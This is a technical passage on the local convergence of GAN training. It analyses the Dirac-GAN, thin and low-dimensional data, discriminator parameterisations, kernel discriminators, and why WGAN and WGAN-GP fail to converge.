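K_DD often has zero eigenvalues, because some changes to the discriminator leave its scores on real data unchanged. Nagarajan and Kolter treat these changes as moves between equivalent discriminators and remove them from the analysis. This is valid only if the changes don't affect the generator either, so the proof needs qᵀK_DG = 0 for every such direction q in the discriminator's parameters.

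To show this, Nagarajan and Kolter write the product as an integral over all points x,

qᵀK_DG = ∫ (q·∇ψD(x)) ∇θ p_θ(x) dx,

where p_θ is the density of the generated samples. The first factor is zero on the data's support, because q changes no real score. The second is zero outside the support, because by the fourth assumption no nearby generator puts samples there. The integral is therefore zero.

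If the generator's distribution has no density, there is no p_θ to differentiate. But we can write the same quantity as an average over the noise. Let δ(x) = q·∇ψD(x) be the change in the score of x when the discriminator's parameters move along q. By the chain rule,

qᵀK_DG = E[∇xδ(G(z)) · ∂G(z)/∂θ].

This formula contains the slope of δ at the data, whereas K_DD contains only its value there. Whether zero values imply zero slopes depends on the set where δ is zero. In the plane, the function δ(x, y) = y is zero along the x-axis but has slope 1 in the y direction. This is possible because a line has no area. If a smooth function is zero on a set with positive area, its slope is also zero at almost every point of that set.

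So if the data have a density, a change that leaves all real scores at zero also has zero slope at almost all real samples. The change then gives the generator no gradient, and qᵀK_DG = 0 whether or not the support moves. Without a density, the slope can take any value in directions leading away from the support. Nagarajan and Kolter state their theorem in terms of supports, but because of this step in the proof, Mescheder and colleagues can reasonably describe the dividing line as absolute continuity.

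### Data on a line segment

The smallest example with directions both along and across the data uses a line segment in the plane. The data are the points (u, 0), with u uniform on [0, 1]. The generator outputs (u, θ), a copy of the segment at height θ, which matches the data when θ = 0. The discriminator is D(x, y) = ax + ψy, with slope a along the segment and slope ψ across it.

Here ∇ψD, taken over both discriminator parameters, is simply the point (x, y). On the data y is always zero and the average of x² is 1/3, so

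K_DD = ( 1/3  0 ; 0  0 ).

The average generated point is (1/2, θ), and its derivative with respect to θ is (0, 1), which is K_DG. With the standard loss the equations near the equilibrium are

da/dt = −a/6,  dθ/dt = −ψ/2,  dψ/dt = θ/2.

The slope a decays at the rate 1/6 because it gives real samples nonzero scores. The slope ψ gives every real sample a score of zero, so it has no damping. Together, ψ and θ form a Dirac-GAN with eigenvalues ±i/2 inside the larger GAN.

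Under the exact equations, θ and ψ circle as they do in the Dirac-GAN. Let m be the average of f′(au + ψθ) over u. Then θ changes at the rate −ψm and ψ at the rate θm, so θ² + ψ² stays constant however a changes. With infinitely small steps, the segment moves up and down through the correct position forever. Each simultaneous step of size h multiplies θ² + ψ² by 1 + h²m², as in the Dirac-GAN.

These data are spread along a segment, and the generator matches their distribution along it exactly. More real samples would not help, because they all have y = 0 and so give no information about the slope across the segment.

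Whenever θ is not zero, the two segments do not overlap, so some function separates them perfectly. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), by Martin Arjovsky and Léon Bottou, shows more generally that a perfect discriminator exists if the supports are disjoint or lie on low-dimensional surfaces. The paper uses this to explain why training becomes unreliable as the discriminator improves. The segment's oscillation has the same geometric cause but does not require a good discriminator, since it occurs even with arbitrarily small ψ, when all scores are close to zero.

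### Discriminator gradients perpendicular to the data

The same separation applies to curved surfaces. Suppose that the data fill a d-dimensional surface in n dimensions, and that a change to the discriminator keeps all real scores at zero. The change in score, δ, is then constant along the surface, so its gradient at each data point has no component along the surface. It can still have a component in any of the n − d perpendicular directions. The formula for qᵀK_DG reduces to

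qᵀK_DG = E[(perpendicular slope of δ at G(z)) · (perpendicular part of ∂G(z)/∂θ)].

A hidden slope therefore matters when the generator can move samples off the surface. Mescheder and colleagues proposed that such slopes explain the instability of GANs in general, if the discriminator class is large enough to contain them.

The convergence proof fails for such data, but a GAN trained on them need not oscillate, because an undamped slope can lose energy through other parameters. For example, we can change the generator in the segment example to (u + cθ, θ), where c = 0 gives the original example. For any other c, θ moves the segment diagonally, and all eigenvalues of the three-by-three Jacobian have negative real parts. This is because raising the segment now also shifts it sideways, which disturbs the damped slope a. The complex pair of eigenvalues has a real part of about −0.04 for c = 1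 and −0.0007 for c = 0.1.

This GAN converges even though its one-dimensional support moves and one discriminator slope does not affect the discriminator's output on real samples. But the convergence depends on the generator being unable to shift the segment sideways and upwards independently. If it can, with output (u + β, θ) and separate parameters β and θ, then θ and ψ again form an undamped pair.

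In general, an undamped rotation requires a discriminator direction q that leaves the real scores unchanged (K_DD q = 0) and for which the generator's response feeds back into q alone (K_DG K_DGᵀ q is a positive multiple of q). The segment example has such a direction, and the diagonal version does not. For large networks whose parameters each affect many aspects of the output, we cannot tell from the dimension of the data alone whether such a direction exists. A nearly isolated direction would be almost as harmful, because its damping would be very weak.

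### Thin distributions that do have a density

If the data have a density concentrated close to a surface, the theorem applies, but the damping may be very weak.

To see how thinness affects training, replace both point masses of the Dirac-GAN by Gaussians with standard deviation s. The data have the distribution N(0, s²), the generator outputs θ + sz with z a standard Gaussian, and the discriminator is still D(x) = ψx. Both distributions have densities, and their support is the whole line for every θ, so all four assumptions hold. Since ∇ψD(x) = x,

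K_DD = E[x²] = s²,  K_DG = d/dθ E[θ + sz] = 1,

and the Jacobian is

J = ( 0  −f′(0) ; f′(0)  2f″(0)s² ).

Its eigenvalues solve μ² − 2f″(0)s²μ + f′(0)² = 0, so they are

μ = f″(0)s² ± √(f″(0)²s⁴ − f′(0)²).

Mescheder and colleagues derive the same eigenvalues for the Dirac-GAN with Gaussian noise added to its samples. For the standard loss and s² below 2, both eigenvalues have real part −s²/4 and absolute value 1/2. As s approaches 0, the damping disappears and the rotation speed approaches 1/2, its value in the Dirac-GAN without noise.

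The cost in training steps follows from these eigenvalues, although neither the 2017 nor the 2018 analysis gives step counts for this example. For simultaneous descent,

|1 + hμ|² = 1 − hs²/2 + h²/4.

The term hs²/2 comes from the damping and h²/4 from the outward drift of simultaneous steps. The damping outweighs the drift only if h is below 2s². The best learning rate is h = s², which gives 1 − s⁴/4. Each step then multiplies the error by about 1 − s⁴/8, so reducing it by a factor of e takes about 8/s⁴ steps.

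Alternating descent does much better. Its combined step, with the generator first, has the matrix

( 1  −h/2 ; h/2  1 − hs²/2 − h²/4 ),

whose determinant is 1 − hs²/2. As long as the eigenvalues are complex, their squared absolute value equals this determinant, so the drift term h²/4 is gone. Reducing the error by a factor of e takes about 4/(hs²) steps, and h does not have to shrink along with s.

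| Standard deviation s | Largest stable h, simultaneous | Steps at the best h, simultaneous | Steps at h = 0.1, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 130 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 80,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 800 million | 400,000 |

The table lists the number of steps needed to reduce the error by a factor of e. Making the distribution ten times thinner multiplies this number by 10,000 for simultaneous descent at its best learning rate, and by 100 for alternating descent at a fixed learning rate.

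At s = 0.1, simultaneous descent with h = 0.1 moves away from the equilibrium by about 0.1% per step. The Dirac-GAN's rate near its equilibrium is about 0.125%, so the two are hard to tell apart at this learning rate, even though the first GAN has a convergence theorem and the Dirac-GAN provably never converges.

Whether the data count as thin depends on the scale of the parameters. If we measure positions in units of s, replacing θ by θ/s and ψ by sψ, the Jacobian becomes the one for s = 1 and gradient descent on the new parameters converges quickly. Similarly, for a thin straight strip in the plane, we can stretch the coordinate across the strip. On a curved surface, the thin direction changes from place to place, so no single rescaling of the coordinates removes the problem. To rescale correctly everywhere, we would have to know the shape of the surface, which is what the generator is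 supposed to learn.

Exact results for larger GANs with noisy low-dimensional data are recent. In *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments*, Bond and Doğan (2026) study a linear generator that learns a low-dimensional subspace hidden in noise. The model's equilibria form a continuous family, and the researchers derive a stability test from the part of the Jacobian that describes movement away from this family. Stability depends on the learning rates, the noise level, and whether the generator's hidden variables vary as much as those of the data. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem does not cover this model because the loss is linear in the discriminator's score and the discriminator's weights are constrained.

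### Eigenvalues measured on a ring of narrow Gaussians

In *The Numerics of GANs* (2017), Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger measured the eigenvalues of an actual GAN, a year before the Dirac-GAN paper. Their data came from eight Gaussians spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, each with standard deviation 0.01. This distribution has a density in the plane, but almost all of its probability lies in eight small regions.

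Both networks had four hidden layers of 16 units, for about 2,000 parameters in total, and the generator received 16 noise variables. The networks trained for 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 with RMSProp, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. With ordinary simultaneous updates, the generated samples jumped between the eight spots and never settled.

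They used their own modified update rule, which adds damping, to reach the neighbourhood of an equilibrium. There they computed the eigenvalues of the original Jacobian, and most lay very close to the imaginary axis.

This matches the Gaussian calculation's prediction for thin data only qualitatively. The table's figure of 800 million steps for s = 0.01 does not apply to the ring, because RMSProp changes the effective learning rate of every parameter and the networks are far from linear. An eigenvalue near the imaginary axis can also be near zero, and the zero eigenvalues produced by redundant parameters are harmless. Knowing that most eigenvalues lie near the axis is therefore not enough to determine how many are harmful ones with a substantial imaginary part.

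Nagarajan and Kolter remark that the 2017 paper neither proves nor disproves stability. In their 2018 paper, Mescheder and colleagues write that their earlier measurement left open whether such eigenvalues are a general phenomenon and whether they cause the instability observed in practice. The theorem and the segment example partly answer the first question by showing which data can remove the damping. Answering the second requires training experiments that change only the damping.

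## Discriminators for which unregularised training does converge

If we keep the Dirac-GAN's data and generator but choose a different discriminator, training can converge without any noise or penalty.

### A bias does not help, but an exponential does

Adding a bias, D(x) = ψx + b, leaves θ and ψ circling, because training damps the bias but not the slope ψ. The bias changes at the rate f′(ψθ + b) − f′(−b). Near the equilibrium, b contributes −b/2 to this rate, because a nonzero bias gives the real sample a nonzero score.

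Mescheder and colleagues give an example that converges, D(x) = ψ exp(x). Its vector field is

v(θ, ψ) = (−ψ exp(θ) f′(ψ exp(θ)), exp(θ) f′(ψ exp(θ)) − f′(−ψ)).

The only equilibrium is still (0, 0). With the standard loss the Jacobian there is

J = ( 0  −1/2 ; 1/2  −1/2 ),

and its eigenvalues solve μ² + μ/2 + 1/4 = 0, which gives −1/4 ± i√3/4. The parameters spiral inwards. Each lap takes about 14.5 units of time and reduces the distance by a factor of almost 40. Simultaneous descent converges locally for any learning rate below 2.

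Near 0, exp(x) is approximately 1 + x, so the discriminator ψ exp(x) behaves like ψx + ψ, a line whose bias equals its slope. Changing the slope therefore also changes the score of the real sample at 0. As a result, K_DD, which measures how strongly the discriminator's parameters affect real scores, is 1 instead of 0.

Unregularised training converges with the discriminator ψx + ψ but not with the one that has a free bias, even though the latter can represent every line of that form and many others.

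Two discriminators that represent the same functions can behave differently in training, because gradient descent depends on how the functions are parameterised. Suppose the data point is at 1. With D(x) = ψx + b, training converges, and the slowest eigenvalues are about −0.06 ± 0.37i. With D(x) = ψ(x − 1) + b, which describes the same lines, training circles the equilibrium instead of converging, because the slope ψ again has no effect on the score of the real data point.

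The loss matters too. With the relativistic pairing loss, the exponential discriminator has the objective f(ψ(exp(θ) − 1)). In continuous time the quantity

ψ²/2 + θ + exp(−θ)

then stays constant, and the parameters follow closed curves around the equilibrium. A general formula from Huang and colleagues explains why. For this loss K_DD contains only differences of ∇ψD between pairs of real samples, and these are all zero if the data are a single point.

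### A quadratic discriminator creates its own damping

Mescheder and colleagues also consider the discriminator D(x) = ψ₁x² + ψ₂x. It gives the real sample at 0 a score of 0 for all parameters, so K_DD is zero, as in the original Dirac-GAN, but training can still converge.

Write f′ for f′(D(θ)). The parameters change at the rates

dθ/dt = −(2ψ₁θ + ψ₂) f′,  dψ₁/dt = θ² f′,  dψ₂/dt = θ f′.

All three are zero exactly when θ = 0 and ψ₂ = 0, so every value of ψ₁ gives an equilibrium. At such a point the Jacobian for θ and ψ₂ is

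J = ( −2f′(0)ψ₁  −f′(0) ; f′(0)  0 ).

Its eigenvalues solve μ² + 2f′(0)ψ₁μ + f′(0)² = 0, so

μ = f′(0) · (−ψ₁ ± √(ψ₁² − 1)).

There is also a zero eigenvalue, which only describes movement along the line of equilibria. Equilibria with positive ψ₁ attract nearby parameters, and those with negative ψ₁ repel them. If ψ₁ is positive, the score has a minimum at the data point. The generator moves towards lower scores, so it returns to that point.

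The rate of change of ψ₁ is θ²f′, which is positive whenever θ is not 0. As long as the generator is wrong, the valley therefore gets deeper or, if ψ₁ is negative, the hill gets flatter. In continuous time we can also calculate where this process ends, since

θ² + ψ₂² + 2ψ₁²

stays constant. The rates of the three terms are −(4ψ₁θ² + 2ψ₂θ)f′, 2ψ₂θf′ and 4ψ₁θ²f′, which add up to zero. Because ψ₁ keeps rising but cannot exceed a fixed bound, θ and ψ₂ must both go to zero. If the constant is C, ψ₁ ends at √(C/2). Starting from θ = 1 with a flat discriminator, for example, training converges with ψ₁ at about 0.71. This holds for every start that is not already an equilibrium, so here convergence is global.

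The original Dirac-GAN also had a conserved quantity, θ² + ψ², but it contained only the two oscillating parameters. Here the oscillation can die out because the conserved quantity also includes ψ₁, whose term can make up its entire value.

Mescheder and colleagues point out that finite learning rates limit this result. The table below applies the earlier bound on h to the standard loss.

| ψ₁ at the equilibrium | Eigenvalues | Largest stable h, simultaneous |
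|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.05 ± 0.50i | none |
| 0 | ± 0.50i | none |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.50i | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | 4 |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.97 | 0.2 |

For large ψ₁ the limit on h is about 2/ψ₁, because a larger step carries the generator past the data and leaves it farther away than before. The small eigenvalue also slows convergence. At ψ₁ = 10 and h near 0.2, reducing the error by a factor of e takes about 200 steps. No step lowers ψ₁, so once it is too large for the learning rate, training stays unstable.

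### Energy solutions: a valley along the data

Mescheder and colleagues generalise the quadratic example to what they call energy solutions, in which the discriminator forms a valley along the whole support of the data. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The generator reproduces the data, whose support is a smooth surface. On this surface the score and its slope are zero, and the score curves upwards in every direction that leads off the surface.
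- The loss satisfies f′(0) > 0 and f″(0) < 0.
- The correct generators form a smooth family, and any step away from this family moves some samples off the surface.
- The equivalent discriminators also form a smooth family, and any step away from it gives the generator a nonzero gradient.

Simultaneous and alternating descent then converge locally and exponentially for small enough learning rates.

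The damping comes from the upper left block of the Jacobian, which was zero in Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem. For an energy solution this block is

−f′(0) · E[(∂G/∂θ)ᵀ H (∂G/∂θ)],

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score at the generated sample. In the quadratic example H is 2ψ₁, which gives the entry −2f′(0)ψ₁ above. The formula doesn't contain f″(0), so a valley can supply damping even for the linear loss f(t) = t.

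The third assumption is restrictive because it excludes generators that can make errors along the surface, such as producing the right digits in the wrong proportions. Training may still converge for such generators, but in the line-segment example it failed to converge with a linear discriminator when the generator could shift the segment both sideways (by β) and upwards (by θ).

Adding a quadratic term gives the discriminator D(x, y) = ax + ψ₂y + ψ₁y². Near an equilibrium, the linearised dynamics of θ and ψ₂ have the same eigenvalues as in the quadratic example, so this pair is damped if ψ₁ is positive. The other pair, β and a, is also damped, with eigenvalues of about −0.08 ± 0.49i, because changing the slope a changes the scores of real data. The valley formed by the quadratic term corrects errors perpendicular to the data segment, while K_DD corrects errors along it. The theorem does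 not cover this GAN because changing β moves the segment only along its own line.

Mescheder and colleagues suggest that energy solutions may partly explain the success of discriminators built from autoencoders, networks that compress a sample and then reconstruct it. These discriminators base their score on the reconstruction error. For data on the x-axis, an autoencoder that maps (x, y) to (x, 0) has squared error y², which forms such a valley.

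According to *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), the first of these models, EBGAN, trains more stably than the original GAN, and its successor BEGAN is also stable. This is weak evidence for the suggestion, partly because BEGAN also uses a control mechanism to balance the two networks, which could account for its stability. More direct evidence comes from Mescheder and colleagues, who trained on a circle in the plane and found that an ordinary unregularised discriminator had formed a valley.

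### Full-rank solutions: no hidden changes in the last layer

The exponential discriminator belongs to another class, full-rank solutions. The last layer of a discriminator usually computes a weighted sum of features, so we can write D(x) = w·φ(x), where the earlier layers produce the feature vector φ(x). At a full-rank solution, the generator reproduces the data and the weights w are all zero. The loss must satisfy f′(0) ≠ 0 and f″(0) < 0, the correct generators must again form a smooth family, and the features must meet two conditions:

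- The second-moment matrix E[φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ], averaged over the data, has full rank.
- Any step of the generator away from the correct distribution changes the average of φ(G(z)) in proportion to the size of the step.

The first condition means that every change to w changes the score of some real sample, so every part of w is damped. Changing the earlier layers has no effect on the score while w is zero. The second condition ensures that the discriminator detects every error of the generator. Under these conditions, unregularised training again converges locally and exponentially.

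For the exponential discriminator, the matrix is the single number exp(0)² = 1. The linear discriminator with a bias has the features (x, 1), which equal (0, 1) at the data point, so its matrix has rank 1 instead of 2. The rank cannot exceed the number of distinct data points, so only a single feature works for the Dirac-GAN, which has one data point.

The second condition is harder to meet for large networks because it requires at least as many features as there are independent ways to change the generator's distribution. In the network that Mescheder and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the discriminator's last layer receives 4,096 features, while the generator's first layer alone has 256 × 4,096, or about a million, weights. The condition could hold only if at most 4,096 independent changes to the generator's weights affected its distribution, which seems very unlikely. If the features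 do not reflect an error, the generator need not oscillate, but when w = 0 it receives no gradient to correct the error.

Mescheder and colleagues propose that full-rank solutions may help explain why batch normalisation was useful in early GANs. Batch normalisation rescales each feature to a fixed mean and variance within a batch of samples, which stops individual features from becoming constant on the data. It does not guarantee full rank, since two identical features would still make the matrix singular.

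Huang and colleagues repeat the suggestion for early GANs that used normalisation layers and no gradient penalty. They also report that batch normalisation often severely impairs training, because it makes each sample's score depend on the other samples in the batch. It can therefore harm training even if it helps with the rank.

Neither theorem shows how often its assumptions hold. Mescheder and colleagues write that it is unclear when energy or full-rank solutions exist for high-dimensional data, and that suitable features may be much harder to find than an equilibrium of penalised training. Bond and Doğan analyse a quadratic discriminator in high dimensions, with the score |Wᵀy|² for a sample y. But they require the columns of W to be orthonormal, so the score cannot become zero on their noisy data, and their equilibria are neither energy nor full-rank solutions.

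### Why unrestricted discriminators are not an answer

Khrulkov, Babenko and Oseledets (2021), in *Functional Space Analysis of Local GAN Convergence*, studied discriminators that can be any function, which might make these conditions unnecessary. In their analysis, training updates the functions directly instead of network weights. They assume that the data have a positive density everywhere, so the analysis does not cover data without a density.

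In their analysis, the size of a change to the discriminator is its average square over the data, so a change with no effect on real scores has size zero and drops out. With the standard loss, every remaining change to the scores is damped at the same rate, and the eigenvalues solve

μ² + μ/2 + ξ/4 = 0.

The positive numbers ξ depend only on the data distribution. The smallest is the Poincaré constant. If the distribution consists of nearly separate parts, this constant is small and training is slow.

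For a Gaussian with standard deviation s, the smallest ξ is 1/s². As s shrinks, the damping stays the same but the rotation becomes faster. The largest stable learning rate for this pair of eigenvalues is 2s², the same limit as for the linear discriminator on thin Gaussians. A point mass has no density, and the slope of a function known only at that point is undefined. Khrulkov and colleagues therefore suggest smoothing such data with Gaussian noise first, which changes the problem.

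### Kernel discriminators

Kernel discriminators are also very flexible, but their analysis does cover point masses. With a Gaussian kernel, each training step adds a bump of width σ to the score function at every generated sample and subtracts one at every real sample. *Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2022) analyses this process for data made of finitely many points. The analysis uses the linear loss f(t) = t and a penalty of strength λ on the size of the discriminator, which makes old bumps fade. It also assumes that the real points are many kernel widths apart, so each generated point is affected by at most one of them.

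For one real and one generated point of mass 1, with equal learning rates, the eigenvalues at the data point solve

μ² + λμ + 1/σ² = 0.

All the damping comes from the penalty. Without it the eigenvalues are ±i/σ, so the flexible discriminator does no better in this test than a linear one. A Gaussian bump centred on the data point is flat at its top, and the discriminator can change the slope of its score there without changing the score of the real point. For the same reason, the standard loss would add no damping to this pair.

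For λ = 0, Becker and colleagues refer to the endless cycle of the original Dirac-GAN. But Mescheder and colleagues proved that result for a linear discriminator, whereas a Gaussian kernel can also create curvature. In continuous time, the score's curvature at the data point can only rise while the generated point is elsewhere, as ψ₁ does in the quadratic example. Small oscillations should therefore create a valley in the score and die out, although the linear test cannot detect this.

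A valley can also form if the real and generated masses differ. Let Δ be the mass of a real point minus the total mass of the generated points nearby. When these generated points are all at the real point, the equilibrium score has curvature Δ/(λσ²) there. If Δ is positive, the score has a valley and the equilibrium is stable for small enough steps. If Δ is negative, the score has a hill, and several generated points are always unstable because they can slide off in different directions. A single generated point can remain stable if Δ is only slightly negative.

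This rules out exact mode collapse in a GAN with equally many real and generated points of equal mass, since two generated points cannot settle on the same real point. But Becker and colleagues show that small groups of generated points can settle at a distance proportional to σ from a single real point, which is almost the same as collapse when the kernel is narrow. They also prove that a generated point far from all others can travel in a straight line forever, because the discriminator has raised the score where the point has been and this keeps pushing it onwards.

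Their experiments used four real points on a circle and ten on a sphere in ten dimensions, with 100 runs for each kernel width. On the circle, narrow kernels often let points escape, and very wide ones led to large oscillations. The weak penalty probably contributed to them. With λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, the linear approximation predicts that a small oscillation around a matched point shrinks by only about 18% over the full 40,000 steps.

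A follow-up, *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2023), gives exact convergence rates. It shows that training is stable for every Δ between 0 and p if the discriminator's learning rate is below 2/λ and the generator's is below λσ². The generator's limit goes to zero as the penalty λ does. Narrowing the kernel speeds up convergence only until the rate at which old bumps fade becomes the limit.

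These analyses assume a fixed kernel. In a related type of GAN, the discriminator is a network that learns the kernel during training. *Stability Analysis Framework for Particle-based Distance GANs with Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2023) finds that this training is unstable and that a penalty on the discriminator's gradient stabilises it.

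## Why Wasserstein critics do not cure the failure

A year before the Dirac-GAN paper, Martin Arjovsky and Léon Bottou blamed unstable training on discriminators that become too good. Their diagnosis led to the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), which uses a different loss and limits the discriminator's slope. But on the Dirac-GAN, gradient steps with the new loss still fail to converge.

### Perfect discriminators and vanishing gradients

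Suppose the real and the generated samples lie in two bounded regions a distance d > 0 apart. A smooth function can then equal one constant within d/3 of the real samples and a different constant within d/3 of the generated ones. This function separates the two perfectly, but it is flat around every sample, so the generator receives no gradient. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* proves this and shows that it also holds for low-dimensional surfaces that cross, because the crossing points normally have probability zero.

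The paper also covers discriminators that are only nearly perfect. There the discriminator outputs a probability between 0 and 1. If its values and slopes together differ from those of a perfect discriminator by less than ε, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than

M · ε/(1 − ε),

where M bounds how strongly the generator's parameters move its samples. In the Dirac-GAN M is 1, so ε = 0.01 leaves a gradient of at most about 0.01.

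To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 and 25 epochs, froze the generator each time, and trained a new discriminator. It reached 100% accuracy at telling real images from generated ones, sometimes within 50 steps, even when the generated images looked good. A density concentrated in a very thin region could give the same result, so the experiment doesn't prove that the data distribution has no density.

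### A distance that changes continuously

In the Dirac-GAN, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ other than 0, so it does not change as the generator gets closer to the data without reaching it. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here all the mass must move from θ to 0, so the distance is |θ|, which falls steadily as the generator approaches the data.

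Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, proved that the Wasserstein distance depends continuously on the generator's parameters whenever the generator's output does. The distributions need not have densities. To compute the distance, they used a duality theorem, which in the sign convention used so far reads

W = max ( E[D(G(z))] − E[D(x)] ),

where the maximum runs over all functions D whose slope is nowhere above 1. The expression in brackets is the objective L with f(t) = t. A WGAN therefore trains its discriminator, called a critic, with this linear loss and a limit on the slope. In the Dirac-GAN the best critic has ψ = 1 if θ is positive and ψ = −1 if it is negative. The generator's gradient then has strength 1 at any distance from the data.

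Arjovsky and colleagues limited the critic's slope by clipping each of its weights to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after every update, a method they called "clearly terrible".

The critic's gradient equals the gradient of the Wasserstein distance only if the critic is optimal. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore recommend training it to optimality, but their algorithm takes only five critic steps per generator step. Practical GANs had always made this compromise. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the original GAN paper, rejects fully optimising the discriminator in every round as "computationally prohibitive" and likely to cause overfitting on finite data.

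The continuity of the Wasserstein distance thus supports a procedure that WGANs do not follow. Mescheder (2018) makes the matching point about the original GAN in *On the convergence properties of GAN training*, the note that preceded the joint paper. A discontinuous divergence rules out finding the equilibrium by optimising the discriminator fully before each generator step, but it does not show that other gradient methods must fail. For example, training with the exponential discriminator ψ exp(x) converges for point masses, even though their Jensen–Shannon divergence jumps at θ = 0.

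### WGAN circles the equilibrium

In the Dirac-GAN with f(t) = t, the objective is ψθ plus a constant. Let g₀ be the largest slope that clipping allows. The best slope jumps from −g₀ to g₀ as θ changes from negative to positive, but each critic step changes the slope by only hθ, so the critic takes longer to adjust when the generator is closer to the data. With g₀ = 1, h = 0.1 and θ = 0.01, the critic would take 2,000 steps to go from −g₀ to g₀.

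Mescheder and colleagues prove non-convergence by contradiction. If the parameters converged to (0, 0), the slope would eventually stay below g₀ in absolute value and clipping would have no further effect. Each simultaneous step would then increase the distance from the equilibrium, as it does without clipping, so the parameters could not converge to it.

Taking n critic steps after each generator step does not help. As with ordinary alternating descent, without clipping the parameters stay on an ellipse around the equilibrium if nh² < 4, where h is the learning rate. For n = 5, this holds for any learning rate below about 0.89.

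Clipping limits the size of the orbit. Suppose the steps are infinitely small and the critic learns n times as fast as the generator. In a large orbit, the critic's slope ψ reaches the clipping limit g₀ and stays there until the generator's parameter θ reaches 0. After that, nθ² + ψ² stays equal to g₀², and the generator swings between −g₀/√n and g₀/√n forever. With g₀ = 1 and n = 5, it swings 0.45 to either side of the data.

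### WGAN-GP pushes the critic away from zero slope

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping pushes critics towards overly simple functions. Their method, WGAN-GP, replaces clipping with the penalty

λ · E[(|∇D(x̂)| − 1)²],

where x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real and a generated sample. They used λ = 10 and five critic steps per generator step.

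The target slope is 1 because an optimal critic has slope 1 along the line between each real sample and its generated match, when the matching minimizes the average distance between paired samples. But the proof only covers pairs whose two samples are at different points. When the generator reproduces the data exactly, the two samples in every pair coincide, and a flat critic is also optimal.

In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so it doesn't matter where the penalty applies. Mescheder and colleagues write it as (γ/2)(|ψ| − g₀)², so λ = 10 corresponds to γ = 20 and g₀ = 1. The vector field becomes

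v(θ, ψ) = (−ψ, θ − γ sign(ψ)(|ψ| − g₀)).

For the parameters to converge to (0, 0), the steps would have to shrink to zero, but the size of a critic step approaches hγg₀ as θ and ψ approach zero. (The supplement to the joint paper gives this limit as hg₀, but the missing γ doesn't affect the argument.) WGAN-GP therefore does not converge to the equilibrium with a fixed learning rate, whether the updates are simultaneous or alternating, except from rare starting points that lead exactly to (0, 0).

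With infinitely small steps, the squared distance from the equilibrium changes at the rate

d/dt (θ² + ψ²) = −2γ|ψ|(|ψ| − g₀).

This is positive whenever |ψ| is between 0 and g₀, so the penalty drives the parameters away from the equilibrium. A perfect generator needs a flat critic, but the penalty is smallest at ψ = ±g₀, where the critic pushes the generator off the data.

With the default values, the Dirac-GAN behaves even worse than it does without a penalty. Suppose training starts at θ = 1 with a small positive slope. The slope rises to about 1 and the generator moves left. Once the generator passes the data, the slope should turn negative, but the penalty pushes it away from zero. The slope stays positive until θ = −γg₀, so the generator ends up close to −20.

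This is partly because there is only one dimension. In the plane, the slope is a vector, which can turn around without passing through zero. The equations there have an exact solution in which the generator circles the data point at distance g₀ and the slope vector keeps length g₀, so the penalty stays zero. The linear test shows that nearby paths approach this circle. If the critic learns n times as fast, the radius is g₀/√n, the same as the generator's swing in a clipped WGAN.

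Gulrajani and colleagues also tried a one-sided penalty, which applies only to slopes above 1. Near the equilibrium of the Dirac-GAN this penalty is zero, so the parameters rotate as in a WGAN without clipping.

DRAGAN, another method from 2017, combines the original GAN loss with a penalty that has a non-zero target slope. Mescheder notes that a similar analysis applies to it. The slope changes at the rate

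θf′(ψθ) − γ sign(ψ)(|ψ| − g₀),

and the size of this rate also approaches γg₀ near the equilibrium. The original loss therefore doesn't help, because the term that prevents convergence comes from the penalty.

### What an optimal critic would change

These proofs assume a fixed number of critic steps per generator step. Mescheder and colleagues stress that keeping the critic exactly optimal, or giving it a suitably faster learning rate, might make WGAN and WGAN-GP converge.

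With an exactly optimal clipped critic, each generator step moves θ towards 0 by hg₀ until θ is within one step of 0. From θ = 0.25 with h = 0.1 and g₀ = 1, θ moves to 0.15, 0.05 and −0.05, and then alternates between 0.05 and −0.05. The remaining error is at most hg₀, and gradually lowering the learning rate h would remove it.

In a clipped WGAN, the generator's swing is g₀/√n, where n is the ratio of the critic's speed to the generator's. A faster critic therefore shrinks the swing, but the swing approaches zero only as n grows without limit.

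Training a WGAN-GP critic until it stops changing may not be enough. In the one-dimensional example, the critic's penalised objective has two local maxima whenever |θ| is below γg₀, one at a positive slope and one at a negative slope. When the generator crosses 0, the global maximum switches to the slope of the opposite sign, but gradient steps from the old slope stay at the maximum that is now worse. The critic would have to find the global maximum each time.

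### WGANs can cycle even when the data have a density

When f(t) = t, the damping block 2f″(0)K_DD of the Jacobian is zero for any data distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter show that training can then cycle forever.

In their example the data are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The generator outputs az + b, with z a standard Gaussian, and the critic is D(x) = w₂x² + w₁x. In the sign convention used here, the objective is

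L = w₂(a² + b² − σ²) + w₁b.

If w₁ and b start at zero they remain there, and the other two parameters follow

da/dt = −2w₂a,  dw₂/dt = a² − σ².

Nagarajan and Kolter start with w₂ = 0 and a slightly below σ. They show that the second half of each cycle mirrors the first, so the parameters return exactly to where they began. A conserved quantity gives the same result more directly. Differentiating shows that

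w₂² + a²/2 − σ² log a

stays constant. Its minimum for positive a is at the equilibrium, a = σ and w₂ = 0, so nearby paths are closed curves around this point.

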